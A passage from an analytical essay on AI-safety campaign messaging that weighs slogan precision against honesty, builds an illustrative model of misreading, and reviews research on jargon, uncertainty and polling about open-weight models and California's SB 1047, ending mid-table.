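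These rules fit together well enough, since "AI could go badly wrong, and nobody knows how likely that is" is simple and also expresses uncertainty. But the same document lists "narratives that we push", some of which are looser. One is that AI models "are not programmed, they are digital brains". It is true and important that models are not programmed, but "digital brains" is a metaphor that may leave people thinking a model has a mind like theirs, even though the next item says that AI doesn't need to be sentient to be dangerous. Another narrative, that existing harms "will only get worse with more powerful AI", is a confident forecast, which the group tells its members not to make.

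The document also forbids tactical self-censorship, meaning that volunteers shouldn't hide how worried they are in order to seem credible. By this standard, a more precise demand can be less honest. Someone who wants to halt all advanced AI development but publicly asks only that Meta stop publishing weights would be hiding most of what they think, and "Pause AI" would be a more candid demand for them to make.

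### The case for precision

Before the Meta protest, Richard Ngo warned that false alarms would count against the movement for years. He expected the Llama models Meta had already released to do more good than harm. Two people replied with the example of climate change. Greg Colbourn wrote that, as far as he knew, climate protesters had not made climate scientists look like alarmists. simeon_c argued that no social movement had ever been well calibrated, meaning confident only in proportion to its evidence. He thought climate campaigners had left large parts of European society with mistaken beliefs, which was bad, but that their alarmism had probably helped them succeed. He also cited the animal campaigner Henry Spira, who was thoughtful in person but used very blunt messages in public.

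Both were guessing, as simeon_c made clear by asking whether anyone knew the research. The climate comparison is also imperfect, because people who distrusted a climate protester could check with climate scientists, who had a long record of measurements and broadly agreed about the cause of warming. AI researchers disagree far more about how dangerous their field is, so an AI campaign that loses its credibility cannot point to a similar consensus.

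No widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had come to light by mid-2025, which gives Ngo some support. This doesn't refute a warning about risk, but someone who remembers hearing that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe" could understandably think it does. A warning about the policy and later models would have held up better, because AISI's testers have since found strong hacking abilities in open-weight models.

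"Unsafe" can mean that people might misuse a model in ordinary ways, or that the model might contribute to a catastrophe. Ngo called using the word in both senses a "motte and bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the critic has gone. A campaigner can easily prove that ordinary misuse is possible and leave the audience believing that the model might contribute to a catastrophe, without intending to deceive anyone.

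Johnston answered that keeping quiet about present dangers would also hurt the campaign, because critics who see talk of extinction as a distraction from existing harms would attack it. He was probably right, but a campaign can mention both dangers without using the same word for them. For example, people need no technical knowledge to understand "People can already misuse these models, and later ones could be far more dangerous."

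A vague demand can also produce the wrong law. A commenter called orthonormal saw no gain in campaigning on moderate harms from today's models when the real fear was extinction, because governments might regulate only those harms. Johnston replied by comparing advanced models to nuclear power plants, which a company can't switch on whenever it likes. If developers first had to meet a long list of safety criteria, the list could cover both copyright and catastrophe, and meeting it would delay them. People with different worries could therefore support the same law.

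This answer works well for laws that delay a release until the developer has met certain conditions. It works less well for laws that forbid particular outputs or require labels on AI-generated pictures. Those laws would satisfy some of the same allies but do nothing about published weights. Miles had another reason to be wary of combining concerns. He told Elmore that if a campaign makes three arguments, opponents can answer the weakest and appear to have won. Elmore agreed that this was true of debates but wasn't sure it was true of public campaigns.

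In the comments on their dialogue, one person predicted that if campaigners dumbed the message down too far, politicians would respond to public pressure with shallow gestures. Another replied that nobody had ever managed to steer governments towards finely judged policies. This person argued that there are many more ways to cripple AI development than to speed it up, so a push in roughly the right direction might be enough, though "with a lot of collateral damage". The first commenter answered that crippling it might give the lead to whichever country or company cared least about safety.

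Their disagreement depends on whether almost any restriction would help, and for open-weight models that clearly isn't the case. In July 2026, American officials considered banning Chinese models. A slogan like "Stop dangerous open AI" would seem to support such a ban, even though it would have left American companies free to publish their own weights. A campaigner who worries about irreversible release would need to say that the developer's country makes no difference.

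Imprecise slogans can also drive away people with technical knowledge. The commenter who feared shallow politics thought the campaign would lose the support of machine learning engineers and researchers if it dumbed down its message. Tamay, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the short slogans and profile emojis of "Pause AI" supporters were inadequate for such a complex subject and could damage the wider community's credibility with onlookers. Someone who ran one of the community's advocacy groups replied that more criticism was probably a good idea, though they expected to find it unpleasant.

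In a later, less accommodating comment, Elmore wrote that effective altruists tend to be "very allergic" to speaking effectively for advocacy, and that most of their reasons for dismissing a pause concerned their reputation with the AI industry and their access to it. She may be partly right, but critics' motives don't show whether a slogan is accurate. A technically informed reader corrected Elmore's mistake about base models, and a campaign that dismisses such readers as allergic to advocacy will miss similar corrections.

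### Being effective and being honest

Miles worried less about the audience than about the campaigners. He compared trying to get a difficult question right to making semiconductors in a clean room, and political argument to mud wrestling. People phrase a claim a certain way because it persuades others, then forget why they did so and "just believe" the distorted version. They also start to feel the confidence they had exaggerated. They may tie their identity to the claim too, which makes it painful to change their minds later. Miles said he noticed this in himself, even though his work was explaining things rather than fighting anybody.

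Miles saw three options: keep to the truth, do what works in politics, or switch between the two. He didn't trust people to keep the two modes apart. Elmore thought they could, and found the fear of contamination excessive, as if "one toe out of line" would end a person's ability to seek the truth. A commenter took a stricter position than Miles, saying that nobody recovers from deliberately deciding to deceive themselves. Elmore replied that people do recover, and that many are truthful about some subjects while fooling themselves about others.

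The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had described a similar conflict in an October 1989 interview for *Discover* magazine. His remarks became notorious, mostly in shortened form, and he reprinted the whole passage in a 1996 reply to a critic. Scientists, he said, have a duty to tell the whole truth, including all their doubts and caveats. But they are also human beings who would like to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they need public support and therefore media coverage. He said they so had to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," and mention few of their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

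The critic, Julian Simon, had quoted the passage in the American Physical Society's newsletter that March. His version left out the last sentence and the phrase about the bind, and included a statement Schneider had never made, that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the false quotation after the issue had gone to press. According to Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world*, Schneider said the part about scary scenarios was meant as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media.

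The full version has not satisfied everyone. When Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) printed the ending that critics tended to omit, the first commenter saw no substantial difference and thought the original also supported unethical behaviour. This reading is harsh, but Schneider's wording makes it understandable. "We have to" sounds like advice, and a balance between effectiveness and honesty implies that one can be too honest. He rejects that implication in his last sentence, but only by saying that he hopes for both.

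Schneider complained that his critics also left out his two solutions. The first was for scientists to look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. The second was for them to write at several lengths, from newspaper editorials to articles and books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the caveats. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences which questions science can address, such as what could happen and how likely it is, and which depend on values, such as what to do about it.

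Writing at several lengths is a reasonable safeguard against the danger Miles described, because campaigners who have written the long version can check their slogans against it. It helps the audience less, since most of them will never read the book. It didn't protect Schneider either, because his critics cut the qualification from a short paragraph. DailyAI cut Elmore's reason for calling Meta's models unsafe in much the same way. A qualification is safer inside the sentence it qualifies. "Publishing the weights of more powerful models could be dangerous" is harder to cut down to something alarming than "AI is dangerous" followed by an explanation.

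### A small model of misreading

A little arithmetic helps to show when a blunt message is the better choice. Let *u* be the share of people reached who understand a message as the campaign meant it. Let *r* be the value to the campaign of one person who reads it rightly, and *m* the value of one who misreads it, which can be negative. The average value per person reached is then:

*V* = *u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

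The numbers below are illustrative. A value of 10 means a person supports exactly what the campaign wants, and a negative value means the message has pushed them in the opposite direction.

| Slogan | Share who understand (*u*) | Right reading (*r*) | Possible misreading | Its value (*m*) | Average (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pause AI" | 0.6 | 6 | "Regulate AI somehow" | 2 | 4.4 |
| "Align AI" | 0.2 | 6 | "Build more AI, and build it well" | −3 | −1.2 |
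| "Don't release weights" | 0.3 | 10 | "Leave AI to a few secretive companies" | −2 | 1.6 |

"Don't release weights" is the most valuable slogan when people understand it correctly, because it names the exact policy, but too few people do. "Pause AI" is worth less when understood correctly, but it has the highest average because even the people who misunderstand it help a little. If those people instead thought the campaign wanted to switch off hospital software, and turned against all AI regulation, the value of a misunderstanding, *m*, might be −6. The average for "Pause AI" would then fall to 1.2, below that of the weights slogan. With these numbers, the two slogans are equal when *m* is −5.

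The likely misreadings are therefore worth more attention than the slogans. Elmore believes calls for a pause work "at all doses", because they also make people more willing to accept weaker safety measures. If so, *m* for "Pause AI" is positive. People also seem to repeat the slogan's meaning fairly accurately. The host of PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson* introduced Elmore's demand as a global pause, "an international freeze", and distinguished it from the more usual calls for regulation or better ethics teams. But he had prepared to interview her, so he is hardly a typical listener. People with power may also misread a slogan on purpose. An AI company could endorse a pause that exempted its own "safety research", and some supporters might think they had won.

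"Align AI" asks developers to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Few people outside the field use "align" in this sense, and those who guess at its meaning may hear a call for better AI products. Elmore preferred "Pause AI" because of this kind of reversal. Miles saw a similar problem with messages to AI companies, since it is hard to tell a laboratory to take advanced AI seriously without also telling it that such AI is possible and very powerful.

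As for "Don't release weights", a commenter on LessWrong's copy of the announcement thread, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, pointed out that releasing a model to the public looks virtuous, so a protest against it could make the developers of more advanced closed models look better by comparison. Elmore replied that the public didn't understand the risks of sharing weights, so media attention would help. Both could be right, depending on whether the coverage explained the risk.

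The model also gives a rough idea of how much explanation helps. Each additional person who understands a message adds the difference between *r* and *m*. That difference is 4 for "Pause AI" and 12 for "Don't release weights", so raising understanding by ten percentage points adds 0.4 to the average for the first and 1.2 for the second. Explanation helps most where the right reading and the misreading are furthest apart. On these invented numbers, the weights slogan would overtake "Pause AI" once slightly more than 53% of the people reached understood it.

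The model leaves out how many people each slogan reaches, and a simple one probably reaches more. It also leaves out differences in how people misread a message, and an engineer or a legislator who misreads it may do more damage than a passer-by. Because the model covers only a single message, it doesn't capture Ngo's concern that a false alarm now would make people less willing to listen later. It also doesn't include how repeating the slogan affects the campaigners.

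Most importantly, the model leaves out honesty. A frightening falsehood that everyone understood and acted on would score very well. A campaign therefore has to rule out false messages before it compares the rest, and it also has to take some care with true messages that people will predictably misread. If many people hear "Pause AI", conclude that the chatbot on their phone is about to kill them, and sign a petition as a result, their mistake counts as a benefit in the model. A campaign that knows about the mistake and leaves it uncorrected because it brings in signatures is deceiving those people, even though the slogan contains nothing false.

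## How much of a technical distinction do people take in?

The comparison of slogans above used invented figures for the share of people who understand each one. Experiments on how ordinary readers handle technical text replace some of that guesswork, but they can't supply the real figures. They mostly measure how a text felt to read, or how much readers trusted it and agreed with it, rather than what readers learned.

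### Jargon and definitions

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) gave 650 American adults three paragraphs to read, each three sentences long, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. They randomly assigned people to a version with ten technical terms in each paragraph or a version that replaced those terms with short explanations in simpler words. Half of the participants could also see definitions by moving the cursor over underlined terms.

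Readers then rated how easy the text was to take in, for example by saying whether the terms felt familiar. On a seven-point scale, the jargon version averaged 4.57 and the plain version 5.27, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is big for a change of vocabulary. People who had access to the definitions found the jargon about as hard as people who didn't.

Bullock and colleagues explain this through "processing fluency", or how easily someone takes in new information. People who struggle with a text feel uneasy, and they tend to blame its subject rather than its wording. Readers who found the paragraphs harder were also more inclined to argue with them or feel pressured by them, and those who did thought the technologies riskier and supported them less.

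The resulting effect on people's opinions, however, was small. By increasing difficulty and resistance, jargon raised perceived risk by 0.11 points and lowered support by 0.08 points, on seven-point scales. Bullock and colleagues call the effects on risk and support large, but they base this on how much of the variation their whole model explains, which is about a fifth. That figure includes differences between readers unrelated to jargon. They also note that they can't be sure the difficulty caused the resistance, because they did not follow people over time.

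The pop-up definitions used the same words that replaced the technical terms in the plain version. Those words helped when they were in the sentence itself, but not when readers had to open a pop-up to see them. A campaign that writes "the file that lets anyone run the model" is therefore probably doing better than one that writes "weights" and explains the term on its website. The experiment doesn't show that a definition printed right beside the term would fail, because readers were free to ignore the pop-ups. Access to the definitions was, however, associated with a difference of 0.22 points in support for the technologies, although Bullock and colleagues don't state in which direction.

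Shulman, Dixon and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, studied how jargon made readers feel about themselves. According to Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science*, they used the same participants, so their paper reports more results from the same experiment and is not a replication. Readers of the jargon version identified less with the scientific community and reported less interest in science and less understanding of it. They also felt less qualified to discuss it, again whether or not they had definitions. In Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, Shulman says, "Too many people think that if they just define their terms, everything is set."

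One experiment with pop-up definitions can't support advice quite that broad. But the loss of confidence should worry campaigners, because people won't sign anything or argue about the issue with a neighbour unless they feel entitled to an opinion.

How far these results apply to AI terms is a matter of inference. The experiment put ten technical terms in three sentences, far more than a campaign would, so a single unfamiliar word on a leaflet probably does less harm. Someone who doesn't know "laparoscopy", one of the terms in the experiment, will at least notice that they don't. But "weights" and "open" are everyday words with a special meaning in AI, so a reader can find "open model" easy to read and still misunderstand it. A scale that measures how easy a text feels would not detect that misunderstanding.

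It is also unclear whether jargon in a campaign against AI would make people uneasy about AI or about the campaigners. In the experiment, jargon made technologies seem riskier, which could help such a campaign, but it also made readers resist the message. None of the messages asked anyone to restrict a technology.

### The danger of making it too easy

Some psychologists worry about the opposite problem, that plain language makes people overconfident. *When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) compared how laypeople responded to articles written for the general public and for experts. The popular articles were far from extensive, as Times Higher Education notes in *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. Yet after reading them, people trusted their own judgement more and were less inclined to consult someone more knowledgeable. Scharrer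 and colleagues call this the "easiness effect", and suggest that a simple account can leave readers thinking they know more or less all there is to know about the topic.

The study attracted a lot of attention for a small study. Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, described it to readers of the British Psychological Society's research digest and reminded them to still rely on experts for consequential decisions. A writer in Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* declined to rely too heavily on the study because only 73 people had taken part.

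That caution now looks justified. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) tested the idea on 1,192 people, about sixteen times as many as the 2017 study, and could not reproduce the easiness effect. It was a conceptual replication, meaning it tested the same idea by a different method, so the 2017 result could still hold for the kind of article Scharrer and colleagues used. But I would put more weight on the larger study, and a campaign has no good reason to make its leaflets harder to read to keep readers humble.

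Difficult language can produce false confidence too. The commentary *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025) discusses nine online experiments in which Cruz and Lombrozo showed nearly 6,700 people explanations of scientific phenomena. Some explanations were complete, while others were circular, meaning they assumed what they were supposed to explain. Each kind came in plain language and in jargon. As the title indicates, jargon could make an explanation satisfying without making it a good one.

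The Meta protesters' phrase "irreversible proliferation" could sound like a reason without giving one. To someone who doesn't know the terms, "publishing weights is dangerous because it leads to irreversible proliferation" amounts to "publishing weights is dangerous because then they are published for good". The sentence leaves out the actual reason, which is that people can remove the safeguards from their copies. Nobody in the forum discussion pointed out the omission, perhaps because they all knew the reason already.

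Even if easy texts do make people overconfident, sending them to an expert would solve only part of the problem. An expert can confirm that nobody can take back model weights once others have copied them. But experts disagree about whether this matters more than the benefits of open release, and the answer depends partly on values.

### Ranges and vague warnings

Campaigners often suspect that people will trust them less if they admit doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people, and then on the BBC News website.

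In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, the rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 when it stood alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the first two averages was small enough to be chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report was almost the same with or without the range, and a little lower with the warning.

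The pooled results of the four online experiments show the same pattern. Each number is the difference, in standard deviations, between a version that states the uncertainty and one that gives only the figure.

| Effect on readers | Figure with a range | Figure with a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

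Some loss of trust in the figure is sensible, because a person who had never realised that the unemployment figure is an estimate should rely on it slightly less after finding out. A campaign should worry about losing trust in the source, but that trust hardly fell when the figure was given with a range.

Unlike "somewhat higher or lower", a range also shows people how wrong the figure might be. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues changed the warning to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower, and halved or doubled the range. Surprisingly, this made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers apparently noticed the doubt and the form it took, but paid little attention to its size.

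People did not notice the mildest hedges. Adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure did not reduce trust, but people still thought the figure was as certain as before. A writer who puts "around" in front of a number may feel honest without having conveyed any uncertainty to readers.

The fourth experiment used immigration figures to test whether a divisive subject changed the result. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less in every version, but they responded to the uncertainty much as everyone else did. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it no less. However, these readers already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness above 5 out of 7, and few campaign groups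 start with that much trust.

An overlapping team repeated the work during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries, who read a text about the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care. The text put the share at about 17%, either with or without a range of 10% to 34%. Including the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A verbal warning of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. All these effects are small, and some were detectable only with a sample of this size.

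AI campaigns mostly talk about the future, so Kerr and colleagues' other study is more relevant to them. The researchers asked 2,309 people in Britain about either the current number of daily COVID deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591 a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Giving this wide range did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or its source. The verbal warning reduced trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier COVID study in which a range around predicted deaths did lower people's general trust in scientists. Their own studies never found that admitting uncertainty raised trust, so a campaign shouldn't expect it to.

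AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes from this research that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". That is a fair summary for measured quantities. But a campaigner who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe has no measurement to put a range around, and much of the doubt is about the quality of the evidence. Kerr and colleagues call this "indirect" uncertainty, and they didn't test it.

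Some figures in the debate over open models can be given as ranges, such as AISI's measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. "Four to seven months" is no more exact than "about half a year", but readers are more likely to notice that it is an estimate. Adding "but this is uncertain" would tell them less than the range does and probably reduce their trust more.

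### Naming an objection and answering it

Campaigners also have to decide whether to mention the other side's case. In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 50 years of experiments on this question. It covered 107 studies and 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*.

Balanced messages tend to be more persuasive than one-sided ones only if they refute the opposing arguments they mention. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that messages that mentioned and refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than messages that ignored them, by a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided ones, by a correlation of 0.05 across 65 studies. If two equal groups read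 the different messages and half of all the readers were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that the better message persuaded about 54% of its readers and the other 46%. With a correlation of 0.05, the split would be about 52.5% to 47.5%.

The two kinds of message have opposite effects because an objection is a reason to disagree. A speaker who raises one without answering it leaves the audience with that reason. Answering it weakens the objection at least somewhat, so the audience will be less impressed when an opponent raises it later. For example, a campaigner who admits that safety researchers benefit from having a model's weights would do better to add that a developer could give verified researchers the weights without giving them to everyone. The answer has to address the objection, and this one would not address the objection that start-ups need open models to keep their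 costs down.

An honest campaign may have to mention objections that have no good answer, particularly to people who are about to make a decision. These averages suggest that doing so does little harm, but with effects this small, many individual messages will have the opposite effect from the average.

The same 2002 paper reviews evidence on whether to be specific, a question that divided the Meta protesters. Across 18 studies, messages with a more specific recommendation were more persuasive than those with a general one (a correlation of about 0.10). One of the studies compared detailed advice on dental care with vaguer advice. In another 17 studies, speakers who stated their conclusion outright were more persuasive than those who left the audience to work it out, and this held equally for less and better educated audiences. Laying out the supporting argument in full also helped (a correlation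 of about 0.14).

Holly Elmore defended giving up specificity to reach more people, and these results may count against her. They don't support the idea that detail in itself puts ordinary people off. But everyone knows what a toothbrush is, and the participants were given a message to read, whereas a campaign can't assume people will read its message. The advice was also for the participants to follow, while a campaign's demand is for Meta or Congress. Still, the results fit the suspicion that the problem with "Don't release model weights" was the word "weights" rather than the exactness of the demand.

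### Opinions after a briefing

A passer-by has a few seconds for a technical point and most experimental participants have a few minutes, but some surveys give people longer. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs respondents on a policy proposal, shows them arguments for and against it, and then asks for their opinion. Experts from each side check that the briefing is accurate and that the arguments are the strongest available. The programme's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,202 American adults about AI in this way between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The programme had run a similar survey in March 2024.

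| Proposal | In favour, 2024 | In favour, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government test before use, for AI that makes decisions affecting people's lives | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure of how such AI was trained, if the government asks | 72% | 74% |
| Ban on deepfakes in political advertising | 84% | 80% |
| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
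| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

Many respondents found arguments against regulation convincing, so they were not simply approving whatever sounded protective. On testing and auditing, each argument against regulation, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation, convinced 59% to 69% of them. The arguments in favour convinced 77% to 84%. Even at the lowest of these figures, more than a third of respondents must have found arguments on both sides convincing, and most people still supported testing and auditing. This is some evidence that a general audience can hear a good case against a measure and still support it.

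The effect of the briefing itself is harder to judge, because the published figures compare one year with another, not the same people before and after they read the material. The verdicts on five of the six proposals moved by four points or less between years. That is consistent with people giving considered answers, but also with similar briefings pushing two groups toward the same answers. The sample came from volunteer survey panels and had a response rate of 7.9%, although the researchers weighted it to match the adult population.

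Publishing model weights was not among the six proposals. The closest was the test before use, but it concerns programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring and health care, and a respondent could support it without considering who holds a copy of the model. The result on training disclosure is more encouraging for campaigns that make technical demands. People rarely discuss how a company trained its AI, yet about three-quarters backed a rule on it after a briefing, having learned that the information would help the government test and audit the programs. A briefing on weights could give people a similar practical reason to care, but it is unclear whether they would then favour restricting open release, since the arguments against restriction would be different and perhaps stronger.

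A deliberative poll, a method James Fishkin developed and now runs at Stanford, would be a better way to find out. Organisers first poll a random sample of the public. Participants then read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts with opposing views and answer the same questions again. This separates what people thought beforehand from what they concluded, which the Maryland comparison does not do. It would be especially useful on open weights, where many first answers are likely to be guesses.

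### Placards, advertisements and meetings

None of these experiments tested a placard, a television advertisement or a public meeting. Everything that follows is therefore inference, and it gets weaker as the setting becomes less like reading on a screen.

A placard has no room for a definition. The jargon experiment suggests replacing a technical term instead of explaining it, and the case for this is probably stronger in the street, where people give a sign even less attention than a paid participant gives a paragraph. A placard also has no room to answer an objection, so it makes little sense to raise one. Any doubt has to fit into a word such as "could". Kerr and colleagues mention a study in which words like "may" and "possibly" did not make statements less credible, so "could" is probably safe to include, though many people may not notice it, just as many didn't notice "estimated".

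A 30-second advertisement has room for about 75 words at an ordinary speaking pace. The full statement of the worry about open weights, given in the discussion of simplification, is 31 words long, so the advertisement could include it and still answer one objection. It would need plain words for "weights", because viewers can't stop to look anything up. It could also easily include a numerical range. We can't tell from the experiments how much of this people would follow by ear while also watching pictures. Bullock and colleagues deliberately left images out, and recognised that this made their test less realistic.

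A public meeting is most like the briefed survey. People have time to hear what the weights are and can ask if they don't understand. The 2002 paper reports that people who think harder about a message become more sensitive to the quality of its arguments, so a campaign with a good case should welcome the scrutiny. But the Maryland researchers wanted a cross-section of the public, while people who come to a meeting about AI have chosen to be there. The Maryland respondents also heard the best arguments from both sides. An audience that has heard only the campaign's speakers may change its mind after meeting someone from Meta.

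Organisers can also use a meeting to collect evidence that most of these studies lack, by asking people as they leave to say in their own words what the campaign wants companies to stop doing. If half of them answer "making AI", the explanation of weights didn't work, even if everyone said it was clear.

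## What do polls and message tests show when respondents do not know the terms?

Three weeks before the protest outside Meta's office, YouGov asked 1,118 American voters whether developers should open-source powerful AI models. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for caution about AI, commissioned the poll. Its *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% were against open-sourcing and 23% in favour. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, took the results to mean that Americans are "wary of the proliferation of powerful AI models".

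AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls, gives the wording of AIPI's question as "we should open source powerful AI models" and notes that voters read brief arguments before they answered. Under the results, AIPI explains that open-sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights. It assumed most respondents wouldn't know what weights are, so it left the term out of the question "at a slight cost of technical precision".

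AIPI was right to tell readers this, but the question still contained a technical term. "Open source" is hardly clearer than "weights" to someone who has never written software. Some of the 47% may have understood that nobody can recall published weights. Others may have reacted to the word "powerful", to an argument they had just read, or to AI in general. In the same survey, 71% said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits and the country should err on the side of caution.

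Another question in the survey avoided technical terms. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 65% of voters thought it more important to keep AI out of the hands of bad actors, and 22% to provide its benefits to everyone. The other 13% chose neither, compared with 30% on open-sourcing. One would expect this gap if the term "open source" left some people without an answer, but the two questions also offered different choices, so the gap is not a clean measure of confusion. The plainer question also isn't about open weights, so someone who wants to keep AI from bad actors may be thinking of identity checks on chatbots.

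### Answers without opinions

A non-attitude is an answer to a survey question from someone who had no opinion on the subject before being asked. The political scientist Philip Converse developed the idea in the 1960s, after finding that many Americans who answered the same policy questions two years apart changed sides apparently at random. People without an opinion still answer because they want to be helpful and assume the question makes sense, and they look for hints in it. A hint can push many uncertain people toward the same answer, so their guesses together look like public opinion. For example, someone who knows nothing about open-sourcing can still work out from the phrase "powerful AI models" which answer a cautious person would give.

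AI Impacts suggests that at least some people say AI will have major consequences when a question prompts them to consider it, but don't carry this view over to their other answers. Half of the respondents to a 2017 poll agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, but respondents to a 2018 survey ranked it around last among 15 possible global risks.

In July 2023, Ipsos used the term "model weights" in a poll about eight commitments AI companies had made. One was to invest in security to protect "model weights, the most important part of an AI system". 72% of respondents supported this, 16% opposed it, and the remaining 12% had no opinion. For the other seven commitments, support ranged from 64% to 77%, and between 9% and 14% had no opinion, so the technical term made no visible difference. The question didn't say what weights do, so people probably ignored the term and approved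 of companies improving their security, though the short description may have been enough. A low share of "don't know" answers is therefore poor evidence that people understood the question.

Even the word "AI" means different things to different respondents. In October 2025, the newsletter Second Raven put an Ipsos question to 500 American adults and used an AI interviewer to ask what they had been thinking about when they answered (*What Do People Really Think About AI?*). People who reasoned from their own daily experience gave almost exactly the opposite answers from those who thought about society. The term "open AI" is likely to cause more confusion, since it is also the name of a company whose leading models are closed.

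Non-attitudes can still help a campaign predict how people will react when they first hear a phrase. AIPI's poll suggests that more American voters would lean against open-sourcing powerful AI than for it. The poll is much less useful for predicting what they would think after a public argument in which Meta, Nvidia and several universities explained the benefits of open models.

### Other questions about open models

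Less than two months after AIPI's poll, OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-technology sector, announced a survey with nearly the opposite result. Angert (2023), in *Research*, reported that 75% of business professionals wanted large language models, the kind behind chatbots, to be open. The respondents, the country and the sponsor's interests all differed from AIPI's, so the gap between the polls doesn't measure the effect of wording, though wording may well have contributed. OpenUK also asked about transparency and access to training data, which makes "open" sound like a company being honest, while in a question about powerful AI the word can suggest a failure to secure the technology.

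AIPI polled 1,040 people on the subject again in June 2024. TIME concluded from the poll that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, which it explained as companies releasing their models' source code. A model's weights are separate from its source code, and a company can publish either without the other. AIPI's note of the previous year had given a different definition of what voters were sceptical about.

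In the same poll, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Taken literally, such a law would also restrict open release, because a developer who puts weights online makes them available in China too. When the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked about an export ban the following January, it told respondents near the end of a long question that critics thought the ban would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models". Respondents had to judge that threat without being told what open source AI models are.

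A result from June 2026 is even harder to interpret. According to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 86% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". AIPI acknowledges that the question didn't specify a mechanism, and describes several, including control over specialised chips, revoking API access, and cutting power to a data centre. Nobody can guarantee an off switch for weights that thousands of people have copied, so, taken literally, 86% endorsed a rule that would forbid anyone to publish the weights of the most powerful models.

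The survey did not ask about open release, so a campaign that reported this result as 86% support for banning open release would mislead people. Most respondents had presumably never considered that the principle they accepted would lead to such a ban, and people often accept a principle and then reject one of its consequences.

People who do know the terms often take a different view. The policy analyst Dean Ball reviewed comments submitted on open models and found that almost all the organisations in favour of severe restrictions were non-profits focused on AI safety. He published the result in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, under the title *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, with the qualification "at least, almost no one who submitted a comment". Commenters choose to take part, and many have a stake in the outcome, so his count shows which organisations would oppose a restriction.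 A poll gives some idea of how the rest of the public might first react to it.

### Two descriptions of one bill

Polls on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models, show how much a description can matter. In July, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found 59% of Californians in favour and 20% against. AIPI's *Poll* of 4 and 5 August found 65% in favour and 25% against. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), conducted by the firm Bold Decision between 9 and 12 August, found 28% in favour and 46% against. Net support, the share in favour minus the share against, was 40 points in the first August poll and minus 18 in the second, a difference of 58 points between polls about a week apart.

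The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives AIPI's July question in full. According to The American Prospect, AIPI used the same opening sentence in a third poll later in August, so the poll in between probably asked much the same thing.

| | AIPI, July 2024 | Bold Decision, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
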